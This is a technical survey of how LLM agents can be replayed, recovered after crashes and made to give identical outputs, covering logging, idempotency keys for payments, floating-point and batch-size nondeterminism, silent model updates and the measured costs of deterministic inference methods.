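Rewinding an agent without fixing the cause of its error often achieves little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The model classed 35 as recoverable by restoring the agent's own state to just before the error. In 56, it attributed the failure to the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have started again with the fault still in place. These figures are rough, since Wang and colleagues neither reran the agents nor compared the model's annotations with human ones. Determinism is a drawback when nothing has been repaired, because a fully deterministic agent returned to the same state with the same input will repeat its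 mistake, whereas one that varies may get it right on the second try.

### What happened, and what would happen now

Products use "replay" to mean either reading back a log, which can show what an agent did, or re-executing the agent, which is the only way to show what it would do now. *NovaFabric* has five replay modes, and only two of them rerun anything. The mode named "exact" only reports whether a record meets conditions for an exact rerun, such as having a seed (the number that fixes the random draws) for every model call.

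Re-execution is a poor way to find out what happened, because small differences add up over a long run. Suppose an agent calls its model 100 times, and each call has an independent 99% chance of repeating its earlier answer when it gets the same input. The chance that all 100 do so is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If each call in a 100-call run has a 99.9% chance of repeating its original output, independently of the others, the whole run has about a 90% chance of repeating. Raising that to 99% would take about 99.99% per call. Real calls aren't independent, which can change the result a lot. If all the mismatches came from a single cause that affects a whole run, such as a change of server, the run could repeat 99% of the time with only a 99% chance per call.

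*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) reports that a network error cut off one of the study's 192 simulated episodes. The researchers reran the episode with the same model, prompts and seeds, but the new run differed from the original even in the part completed before the error. They replaced the whole episode because the second run's ending would not have followed from the first run's beginning.

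With a complete log, they could have restored the finished part and continued from there. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists the requirements. The task, code and settings must stay the same, and the code around the model must behave deterministically, although the live model does not have to. The log must contain every model answer, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. The software must also check that each logged answer goes to the request it originally answered.

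A log can easily omit something that replay needs. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. With the declared settings restored, 42 runs matched the original in printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 did. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in printed output. When only database changes and test results were compared, the gap between the two replay methods shrank from 26 runs to four, with one result unknown. But in one case the same call to an app returned the same response and changed the database differently, a mismatch that a log of responses alone would not have revealed.

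*The Log is the Agent* describes a strict replay mode that catches some of these gaps. If code reads the clock without logging the result, strict replay fails and identifies the event responsible. A log also has no results for calls the agent didn't make in the original run. If a developer changes the prompt and the agent now asks for a second plumber's opinion, the log won't contain that opinion. Khatchadourian points out that the replay needs a rule for such calls.

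### What recording and replay cost

Recording a model call takes little time compared with the call itself. Chawla and Koul measured 23 microseconds for each call they recorded, or 0.008% of the 300 milliseconds they assume a model call takes. They used simulated models and only six recorded failures, so the overhead may well be higher in a production system. But even if writing each answer safely to disk took 3 milliseconds, it would add only 1%. The delay that made pessimistic logging unattractive for fast programs therefore matters much less for agents.

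*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) reports results for agrepl, a tool that records all of an agent's traffic with outside services and later returns the recorded responses with the network cut off. All 250 replays, across five workloads, matched the original, and the median time per step fell by 98.3%. Replay saves this time because it looks up recorded responses instead of calling the model (Taiwrash, *agrepl* project page). The figure does not measure how much recording slows down the original run. The 250 matches are better evidence that the lookup is reliable than that it works for many kinds of agent.

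For work that people keep revising, it may pay to replay some steps and rerun others. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, arrange a job as a graph of steps and give each step *v* an identity

$$k_v = h(\sigma_v, x_v, \{k_u\})$$

where *h* is a hash function, *σ<sub>v</sub>* the definition of the step, *x<sub>v</sub>* a hash of its inputs, and the *k<sub>u</sub>* the identities of the steps it depends on. If the identity is unchanged, the system reuses the stored output exactly. If it has changed, the system runs the step again, along with everything that depends on it.

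Two tests used a policy memo about expanding telehealth, with three runs for each condition. In one test, new material arrived about recruiting staff, which was unrelated to the memo. In the other, somebody edited the criteria that the memo's recommendation depended on.

| Change | Graph with replay | Ordinary agent rewriting the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated material | 7.9 seconds, 382 input tokens | 33.5 seconds, 11,655 input tokens |
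| Edited criteria | 73.6 seconds, 8,461 input tokens | 38.7 seconds, 11,404 input tokens |

When the change was unrelated to the memo, the ordinary agent still rewrote the memo every time, and in two out of three runs it added the recruiting material. The graph left the memo untouched. When the change did matter, the graph was slower because it reran the affected steps one after another. On these figures, the graph saves time only if more than about 58% of changes are unrelated. It kept the memo consistent with its source documents, which the ordinary agent did only partly. Rosen and Rosen, who work at ThruWire, gave only their own system the list of which steps depend on which, so the test can't separate the value of replay from that of the list.

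### Paying twice after a restore

The insurer reopens the burst-pipe claim and the adjuster approves it, so the agent now has to pay the policyholder $4,200.

1. The framework saves a checkpoint. The agent has decided to pay but hasn't yet done so.
2. The agent writes a payment request, makes up the reference number 7301, and sends it to the bank.
3. The bank finds no earlier request with that number and pays.
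4. The agent's server loses power before it can store the bank's confirmation.
5. The framework restores the checkpoint, in which the agent has yet to pay.
6. The agent writes the request again, this time with the reference number 9154.
7. The bank finds no earlier request with that number either, and pays again. The policyholder now has $8,400.

The checkpoint, the agent and the bank all worked as designed, but the bank's duplicate check relies on a retry carrying the same reference number as the original. A model that writes the request again after a restore may choose a different number. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with a simulated bank in which duplicate payments occurred in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. It also collects reports of tool-call problems, many of them repeated calls, from 12 agent frameworks. A deterministic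 model would not fully solve the problem, because the reference number might come from a random-number generator or the clock.

The first part of the repair is to log the result of every payment somewhere that a restore doesn't affect. When the restored agent requests a payment it has already made, the software finds that payment in the log and returns the bank's confirmation without paying again. Elnozahy and colleagues describe the same method for a program that requests the time of day. The system logs the answer and returns it during recovery instead of checking the clock again.

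This isn't enough in the example, because the power failed before the confirmation reached storage. The log would contain a request without a result, and the insurer couldn't tell whether the bank had paid. The insurer needs an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request. The software stores the key before it sends the request, and after the restart it resends the stored request with the same key. If the bank has already paid, it returns the original confirmation. Otherwise, it pays now.

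Ordinary code should choose the key. Wang and colleagues warn that a key derived from the original request may not match the request the model writes after a restore. Rewording one line of the payment memo could cause this. A key made from the claim number alone would block a legitimate second payment for the ruined carpet. The adjuster's approval number would work, with one key for each payment she has authorised. If the restored agent asks for $4,300 under the same approval, the software should stop and refer the mismatch to a person.

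These repairs work only if the receiver checks keys, which the postal service doesn't do. If the server fails while the agent is sending a letter, the insurer may have to risk either sending it twice or not sending it at all.

### How the properties come apart

Logs and keys let the insurer recover cleanly from a crash, but they don't improve the claims agent's decisions.

| Combination | What the claims agent does | What remains wrong |
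|---|---|---|
| Deterministic but irreversible | On every run, it sends the same medical details to the same wrong address | A rerun reproduces the letter but can't make the recipient forget it |
| Reversible but not deterministic | It writes a draft that an adjuster can delete, a denial on Monday and an approval on Tuesday | She can discard either draft, but can't predict the next one |
| Deterministic but inconsistent under rewording | It always approves "the pipe burst" and always denies "the pipe gave way" | Testing one wording a thousand times won't reveal the difference |
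| Consistent but wrong | It applies the exclusion for gradual leaks to every burst pipe, however the claimant describes it | Agreement between runs and wordings makes the error look like a settled rule |

An insurer can correct an agent's mistakes more easily when they are consistent. If the agent wrongly denies every burst-pipe claim, the insurer can search for those claims and reopen them all once somebody notices the mistake. If it instead denies a random 5% of valid claims, the wrongly denied ones have nothing in common, so the insurer has to review every denial. However, the consistent error affects everybody with a burst pipe until someone notices it.

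Rollback can also help produce determinism. LLM-42, a method of running models, checks newly generated tokens and rolls back any that fail the check.

### Controlling only what crosses a boundary

Mandl and colleagues argue that the insurer doesn't need the agent to repeat itself exactly, as long as the insurer controls which results take effect. In their design, the Deterministic Envelope, the agent starts from an accepted state, *s*<sup>−</sup>, and may work in any way, provided its drafts and notes have no effect outside. An exit check then accepts a result *y* only if π(*y*) meets a set of conditions, *C*, where π again picks out the properties that later steps use. An accepted result becomes the next official state, *s*<sup>+</sup>. People fix the conditions before the run, and the agent cannot change them.

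Their example is a coding agent that has to make a payment system reject invalid IBANs (international bank account numbers). The work must meet seven conditions, including that invalid numbers produce a particular error code, existing tests still pass, and the agent doesn't add unapproved libraries or edit the acceptance tests. One run passes. Another uses an unapproved library and fails. A third passes with quite different code from the first, and the process counts those two runs as equivalent. But nobody has specified whether the system should accept IBANs in lower-case letters, so a program that accepts them and one that rejects them could both pass.

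The envelope's boundary is where the output commit rule applies, just before something takes effect outside. Output commit ensures that the system can recover the state behind a payment, while the exit check determines whether the payment is acceptable. An exit check that looked at each payment separately would have approved both $4,200 transfers, so the insurer also needs a log.

The argument is more convincing for code than for decisions about people. Two different programs that pass every test may be equally good. For an insurance claim, the conditions might be that the agent has opened every document, cited a clause that exists in the policy, and stayed within the payment limit. A denial and an approval of the same claim could both meet these conditions, but the difference matters a great deal to the policyholder. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that another run may produce a different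 acceptable result, and suggest narrower limits, comparing several runs, or human review where the stakes are high. They have not yet tested the design in practice.

They also set out how much freedom to give the agent. If an effect is reversible and easy to check, the agent can work at length and software can accept the result. If an effect is irreversible and hard to check, they recommend requiring human approval or not using a language model at that step. A denial letter probably belongs in the second group. The insurer can't take back what the policyholder has read, and checking whether a leak was gradual means reading the same file the agent read.

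## Experiments on why a model answers the same input differently

If the claims agent denies a claim on Monday and approves the same file on Tuesday, the cause may be random sampling, small differences in the server's arithmetic, or a change the provider made to the model or its surrounding service without changing the model's name. Each cause has a different remedy, and the insurer can't tell which one applies by comparing the two decision letters.

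*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports how much the outputs of two older models still varied without the random draw. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. At a temperature of 0, gpt-4o-mini produced distinct texts in about 24% of runs, and llama3.1-8b in about 9%.

### How another customer's request can change a word

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, every 4 disappears in the rounding. If it adds the numbers in pairs, two of them survive:

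$$((1000 + 4) + 4) + 4 = 1000 \qquad (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) = 1010$$

Many servers run models in BF16, a 16-bit number format with roughly this precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the sum is about 1.0078 if the computer adds the two small numbers first, and exactly 1 if it adds 0.0016 and 1 first.

Thinking Machines Lab explains why the order changes from one request to the next. Models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work at the same time. When a batch is large, each core can add up whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine their partial results, as in the second calculation above. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service.

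The resulting differences rarely matter at temperature 0 unless two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two runs on the same question that matched up to one word. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the software wrote a different word and the texts diverged from there. The lead in the first run corresponds to a score difference of about 0.125, which is the smallest step BF16 can express for scores between 16 and 32, so a change in the last bit of one score could have been enough to erase it.

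### One prompt, 1,000 runs

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature 0. The 1,000 responses, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, but later differences brought the number of distinct responses to 80. When the researchers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

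Thinking Machines Lab found that a GPU's result for one input can change with the number of other inputs in the same batch. Its researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time. But when they processed one row of a table alone instead of together with 2,047 others, the result for that row changed. Many engineers had attributed models' varying answers to the GPU's cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which makes the order of addition random if the GPU adds each core's contribution as it arrives. The lab rejects this explanation for language models because running one normally involves no operation of that kind.

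The difference matters because engineers can write software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch, but they can't predict which core will finish first.

Thinking Machines Lab quotes Yuan and colleagues as an example of the explanation it rejects, but their data don't depend on that explanation. They compared different GPUs and batch sizes, which can change the order of addition even if the cores finish in the same order every time.

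In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) later isolated the batch effect on a different model, Gemma 4 31B. He sent each of 70 prompts to the model five times, using a single GPU and eight simultaneous senders. With batch invariance on, all 350 outputs matched those from a run that handled one request at a time. With it off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the model's verdict varied on five. Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic system for assessing documents, so he has an interest in the result, but the comparison changed only one setting.

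### Precision, hardware and the length of an answer

Yuan and colleagues also measured whether these differences affect how often a model is right (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, NeurIPS 2025).

The researchers tested four models on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Each model had 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In the main experiment, the software always picked the most probable token. Each model ran on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The researchers ran every set-up in BF16, in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16) and in FP32 (a 32-bit format).

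For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the standard deviations across the 12 set-ups were:

| Format | Accuracy on AIME'24 (30 problems) | Accuracy on MATH500 (500 problems) | Length of an AIME'24 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.12 points | 0 |

One answer on AIME'24 is worth 3.3 points, so the 9-point figure amounts to fewer than three answers. On the larger test, the spread was about a point. Individual responses were much less stable than the averages. In BF16, responses to more than 90% of the MATH500 problems diverged somewhere in the text, compared with 2.2% in FP32. This instability matters less to a researcher comparing two models' scores than to a policyholder whose claim gets a different answer.

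FP16 did not always give more consistent accuracy than BF16. On AIME'24, the other reasoning model's accuracy varied more in FP16 (6.00 points) than in BF16 (4.60). Answer lengths varied far less for the two models without long reasoning, by about 120 and 210 tokens on AIME'24 in BF16. This was partly because the researchers capped these models' answers at 2,048 tokens instead of 32,768.

These figures pool all the hardware differences. To separate them, Yuan and colleagues measured how much the top token's probability varied in the DeepSeek model before the texts diverged. It tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. They suggest that using more GPUs allows numbers to be added in more orders and that small batches need more sequential steps, but they didn't test either explanation.

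Using FP32 throughout roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. The study's alternative, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. FP32's rounding steps are about 65,000 times finer than BF16's, so rounding seldom flips a near-tie, but it still can because LayerCast doesn't fix the order of addition. The study did not test very large models.

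### Repeatability of hosted models

Customers of a hosted model can't choose its GPUs or batch size, and usually can't find out what they are. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (Rover, Siqueira and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,104 experiments at temperature 0 with fixed seeds. Models run locally reproduced their own text 95.6% of the time, while hosted models did so 22.1% of the time. The hosted models' texts were nearly identical in meaning by an automatic similarity score, but this is less reassuring for decisions, because two letters that differ only in the word "denied" or "approved" could also score high.

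Suzuki ran the main experiment in October 2026 on more recent models. Each prompt contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and one requirement, such as testing at least two meters. The model had to say whether the documents satisfied the requirement, give a reason and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts to seven models five times a day for two days, using two services for each model. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts got differing results on the first day through the developer's own service.

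| Model | Verdict differed | Cited passages differed | Text differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| gpt-6-luna | 14 | 20 | 70 |
| claude-opus-5-5 | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | 13 | 42 | 70 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 0 | 3 | 52 |

Over both days, 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service changed at least one verdict. On one prompt, claude-opus-5-5 answered "satisfied" once, "not satisfied" once and "cannot determine" three times. Five runs can easily miss a verdict that changes one time in ten, so the zeros in the table don't prove stability.

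Most of these results mix deliberate sampling with numerical variation. The OpenAI models and the newer Claude models rejected the temperature setting, and the Gemini models ignored it. Only claude-haiku-4-5 ran at temperature 0 and without reasoning. Its text differed on 31 prompts through Anthropic's service but on two through Amazon Bedrock, with the same model version and settings on the same day. Random draws can't explain that gap, so the two services probably run the model differently, although Suzuki, who could measure them only from outside, doesn't assign a cause. The verdicts differed on four prompts through Anthropic's service and none through Bedrock, which could be chance.

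When Suzuki asked for less reasoning, the number of prompts with differing verdicts rose in seven of the eight combinations that allowed the change, even though a shorter text has fewer near-ties. For gpt-6-luna through OpenAI, it rose from 14 to 42. Some of that model's responses hit the length limit without a usable answer, which counted as a difference, but this happened in only 53 of 1,400 calls across both services. One possible explanation for the increase is that different lines of reasoning often lead to the same verdict, while a model that answers at once is closer to guessing.

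Repeatability also depends on the prompt. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical code every time in one set of experiments at temperature 0, but six cosmetically different versions in 50 runs of another prompt. An insurer would therefore learn more from running its own claims through a model several times than from a published repeatability score.

### What a customer can set

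Temperature is becoming less useful as a control. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove the setting from their requests. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the service ignores any custom value for that model, and *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found the same with DeepSeek R1. Neither Gemini 3.6 Flash nor DeepSeek R1 returns an error, so a developer could set temperature to 0 and wrongly conclude that the random draw is off.

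A seed fixes the random draws, but not the probabilities they are compared with. Suppose the seed produces 0.48, and the software writes "know" if that number is below the word's probability. In the two runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the probability of "know" was 0.4975 in one and 0.4664 in the other, so the same seed would give "know" in the first and a different word in the second. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also distinguishes seeds, which address sampling, from batch-invariant serving, which addresses the arithmetic.

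OpenAI offered a seed with a "system fingerprint", an identifier that changes when the company updates the model or its servers, and promised "mostly deterministic" outputs. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint both match. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed. A developer who asked *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on OpenAI's forum found it marked as deprecated in one interface and missing from the newer one.

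### Changes behind an unchanged name

Setting a seed or a temperature of 0 won't keep answers the same if the provider replaces the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their models. All nine offer model names with a date or version number, and five document how to stay on a fixed version. Only two publish which version each general name currently refers to. One general name, "deepseek-chat", covered ten releases in 19 months.

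DeepSeek documented those releases, and OpenAI announced in its *Changelog* on November 24, 2026 that "chat-latest" now pointed to a newer model. An insurer can avoid such changes by using a fixed version and reading the notices. It has less protection against changes to system prompts, safety filters or request routing, which can alter behaviour while the model stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets an outsider verify that the model now answering is the one in its published safety tests. Such verification is technically possible, at least for the model itself. The hosting company Replicate, for example, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents.

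Choosing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, doesn't guarantee consistent answers if another company hosts it. Hosts may store the weights at different precision. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats the host and the time of the call as part of what the customer is using. Together AI states that it serves gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose the format it uses for the same model.

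Customers can also test for model changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests a single token many times and averages the log probabilities returned. These values vary between calls because of numerical noise, but their average shifts when the model changes. The test detected changes as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only with services that reveal probabilities.

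A shift between two days is harder to interpret. In Suzuki's experiment, gemini-3.8-flash gave the same verdict in all five runs on each day. But between the two days, the verdict changed on one prompt through one Google service and on two prompts through the other, while the model's name stayed the same. Google might have updated something or moved the requests to different hardware.

A change of hardware alone can make a model answer the same input differently. Suzuki ran Gemma 4 31B with batch invariance on one type of GPU and then on another, an H100, using the same software, settings and 650 prompts. The verdict changed on 30 of the prompts. A second H100 machine, eleven days later, reproduced the first one's results exactly. An insurer that runs its own model can therefore repeat a decision bit for bit, but only if it has recorded which type of GPU it used and can still get one.

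## Measurements of what identical outputs cost

A server can compute the same numbers for a request whatever else it is processing, but this usually slows it down. The three main methods are to fix the order in which the GPU adds numbers, to let the order vary and check the resulting tokens afterwards, and to keep every batch the same shape so that the software doesn't change the order. Measured times range from under 1% longer than standard to more than four times the standard time, depending on the method and the test.

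### Fixing the order of addition

GPU software consists largely of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation. A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, even when that leaves some GPU cores idle.

Thinking Machines Lab found that three operations in a language model add up long lists of numbers and therefore need such kernels. Normalization, which rescales numbers, was the easiest to change. For matrix multiplication, the lab used one procedure for every batch size, which ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. The slowdown was large for very small batches.

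Attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens, was harder. Standard software chooses the number of pieces first and then divides the work evenly, so 1,000 earlier tokens might be split into four pieces of 250 or two of 500. The lab fixed the size of a piece instead. The same 1,000 tokens are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the order of addition stays the same however busy the server is.

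The lab timed 1,000 short responses from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42, still 62% longer than the standard software. The lab had not put much work into making its kernels fast.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, then added deterministic modes of this kind. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives timings for the same model on a newer set-up. The deterministic mode took 24% to 46% longer (34% on average) with two of the three attention kernels tested, and 45% to 55% longer with the third. LMSYS recommended using the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

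Both modes now work with more hardware and models. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips and several dozen tested models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, but still labels the feature beta. It also warns of an exception for some unusual model sizes when a model runs on several GPUs. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that the mode also works at temperatures above 0, with a default seed of 42, but one common attention kernel still can't reuse stored calculations from earlier requests in this mode.

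The developers of DeepSeek-V4 built batch invariance into the model's software from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two attention kernels. One processes each text on a single core, which is efficient when there are enough texts to keep every core busy. When there aren't, the other spreads one text over several cores. It is designed to add the numbers in the same order as the first, so a server can switch between the two without changing the result. The developers call the overhead this adds to attention negligible but give no figure.

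### Checking tokens and rolling back mismatches

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those that don't need repeatable answers. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM-42*, using Llama 3.1 8B on SGLang. Ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised this to 931. When the eleventh needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415. If the insurer's denial letter shared a server with ten customers' chats, all ten chats would run at less than half their usual speed.

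LLM-42 generates tokens with the fast kernels and checks them afterwards. Suppose it is writing the denial letter:

1. The server processes the prompt in a way that doesn't depend on other requests and produces the first token, "The".
2. It generates the next four tokens, "pipe had leaked slowly", in a batch with whatever other requests are active.
3. It runs the model over these tokens again in a pass that always has the same shape. Most standard kernels add in the same order whenever the shape is the same, so this pass gives repeatable results.
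4. The checking pass agrees with "pipe had" but produces "been" instead of "leaked". The server keeps "pipe had been", discards the rest and continues from there.
5. The server replaces its stored calculations for these tokens with those from the checking pass. Otherwise, small numerical differences could still affect later tokens.

The user sees a token only after it has passed the check, so the server never has to retract one. Checking is fast because a model can process existing tokens all at once, whereas it has to generate new ones one at a time.

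In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% less than the ordinary mode. Gond and colleagues also ran eight workloads in which all the requests were available at the start. On these, SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than the ordinary mode. Even when every request needed determinism, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of the eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. LLM-42 recomputed at most 10.97% of tokens. When requests arrived over time, the share was typically above 6%, because the batch size changed more often.

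Recomputation rose from 6.81% when the server checked 32 tokens at once to 46.41% when it checked 256, because an early mismatch in a longer check can waste far more work. Short checks use the GPU inefficiently, so Gond and colleagues check short stretches from several requests together.

The prototype pauses every request during a check. It also can't reuse stored calculations from one turn of a conversation to the next, which is a serious drawback for an agent that sends its whole growing history to the model at every step.

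Mismatches are also more frequent on some other models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), who present a rival method in *CORUN*, found that LLM-42 rejected 18% of quickly generated tokens for Qwen3-8B, 24% for Qwen3-32B and 45% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a tiny numerical difference can change the router's choice, after which the two runs perform different calculations. When every request needed determinism, they found LLM-42 slower than batch-invariant kernels, whereas Gond and colleagues found it faster on most of their workloads.

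### Keeping the batch the same shape

CoRun avoids both special kernels and checking by relying on position invariance. A kernel is position-invariant if, in a batch of fixed size, moving a request to another place doesn't change its result. If *X* is a batch of *n* requests, *F<sub>n</sub>* is the kernel's calculation and *P* is any reordering, then

$$F_n(PX) = P\,F_n(X)$$

Batch invariance is stricter, because it also requires the same result when *n* changes. With a position-invariant kernel, the insurer's claim may get the same numbers in the third place of a batch of 256 as in the ninetieth, but different numbers in a batch of 40. The formula covers only reordering. Zhao and colleagues also rely on each request's calculation using its own text and not the contents of the other requests.

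Most standard kernels are already position-invariant, so CoRun keeps them and fixes the batch size. The server processes each prompt by itself (prefill), then generates tokens (decoding) in batches of exactly 256 places, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. Each request keeps its own random-number generator when it moves to another place, so sampling with a seed remains reproducible. Only the few operations that aren't position-invariant, including attention, need special treatment.

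For a batch of 32 requests of varying length, one decoding step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. Across three large models and six workloads, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

CoRun works poorly when the server has few requests. With only one active request, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 places, because nearly all the work went into dummy tokens. Processing prompts one at a time also causes delays. In a test with 300 requests, CoRun processed only prompts for the first 30 seconds, with no decoding, while the standard software finished all 300 requests in 37 seconds. The insurer might therefore use CoRun to rerun a week's claims overnight, but not to chat with customers.

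Zhao and colleagues checked repeatability with 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer. Those answers are short, since Thinking Machines Lab's responses about Feynman first differed after 102 tokens. But Zhao and colleagues also required the probability of every chosen token to match exactly, which can reveal a difference long before it changes a word.

*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) fixes the shape of each batch without processing prompts one at a time. Its main version pads each prompt to a set width, such as a multiple of 64 tokens, and processes a set number of prompts together. This took 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and less than half as long as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The method guarantees identical outputs only while the batch size and width stay the same, so an insurer that moved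 from batches of eight to batches of sixteen might get different answers.

Qi and colleagues also found that a fixed shape doesn't always produce identical outputs. On an H100 GPU, a request alone in its batch gave different answers on repeated runs. The variation stopped when they switched off one of Nvidia's attention routines. Thinking Machines Lab's finding that a GPU repeats the same calculation exactly therefore holds only for some kernels.

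### Defining determinism and proving it

Besides changing the batch size between runs, a server may cut a long prompt into chunks of different lengths. It may also reuse stored calculations from an earlier request, or delete them to save memory and recompute them later. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism in a way that covers all of these changes.

Fix the model and every part of the hardware and software that can affect its numbers. Take any two runs, *T*<sub>1</sub> and *T*<sub>2</sub>, and a request in each, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draw. For each request, list every token it produced together with the exact bits of the scores behind it, and call this list the request's view. The system is deterministic if, for every such pair,

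$$\mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1)$$

where ⪯ means "is the beginning of, or the same as". One run may have got further than the other, but the two must agree as far as both have gone. The definition doesn't require the server to finish, or to be right.

Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition, using two attention kernels with each. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations passed all 784 comparisons. The fourth, SGLang with the Triton attention kernel, passed every test of batching and chunking. But its scores matched in only 3 of 384 cases when it read a text as a prompt after having generated it token by token. On Gemma 3 4B, all four combinations failed some comparisons of every kind:

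| Software | Different batch (of 296) | Different chunks (of 90) | Read instead of generated (of 384) | Stored calculations reused (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Some of Gemma 3's layers use only a window of recent tokens. Whether FlashAttention 3 has to apply that window depends on the length of the longest text in the batch, and applying it affects how the addition is divided up. Another customer's long document can therefore change the numbers for the insurer's short claim, even in a mode meant to prevent this.

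These tests are hard to pass because Qin and colleagues used random text with lengths near the points where software tends to change its method, and compared every bit of the scores, which can differ without changing a word of the output. Gemma 3 also isn't among vLLM's tested models. An insurer therefore can't rely on the mode's name and has to test its own model with its own settings.

Vosti, the system that Qin and colleagues built, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It also has a two-layer proof. One layer covers the engine, the program that schedules requests and manages stored calculations. This layer treats each GPU operation as an unspecified function of a single request's data. A proof-checking tool confirms that every stored calculation equals what a fresh run on the same preceding text would give, and that next-token scores depend only on the request's own text so far.

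The other layer justifies treating GPU operations this way. For each kernel, an automatic analyser proves that the numbers for one request go through the same operations in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Together, the layers imply that two runs with the same prompt get the same scores and choose the same token. They then start the next step with the same text, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

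The proof assumes that the compiler, the GPU and the link between the two layers work correctly. It also assumes that certain numbers never become infinite, which the software doesn't check while running. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, for an engine of 14,000 lines of code. So far, Vosti runs only on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3.

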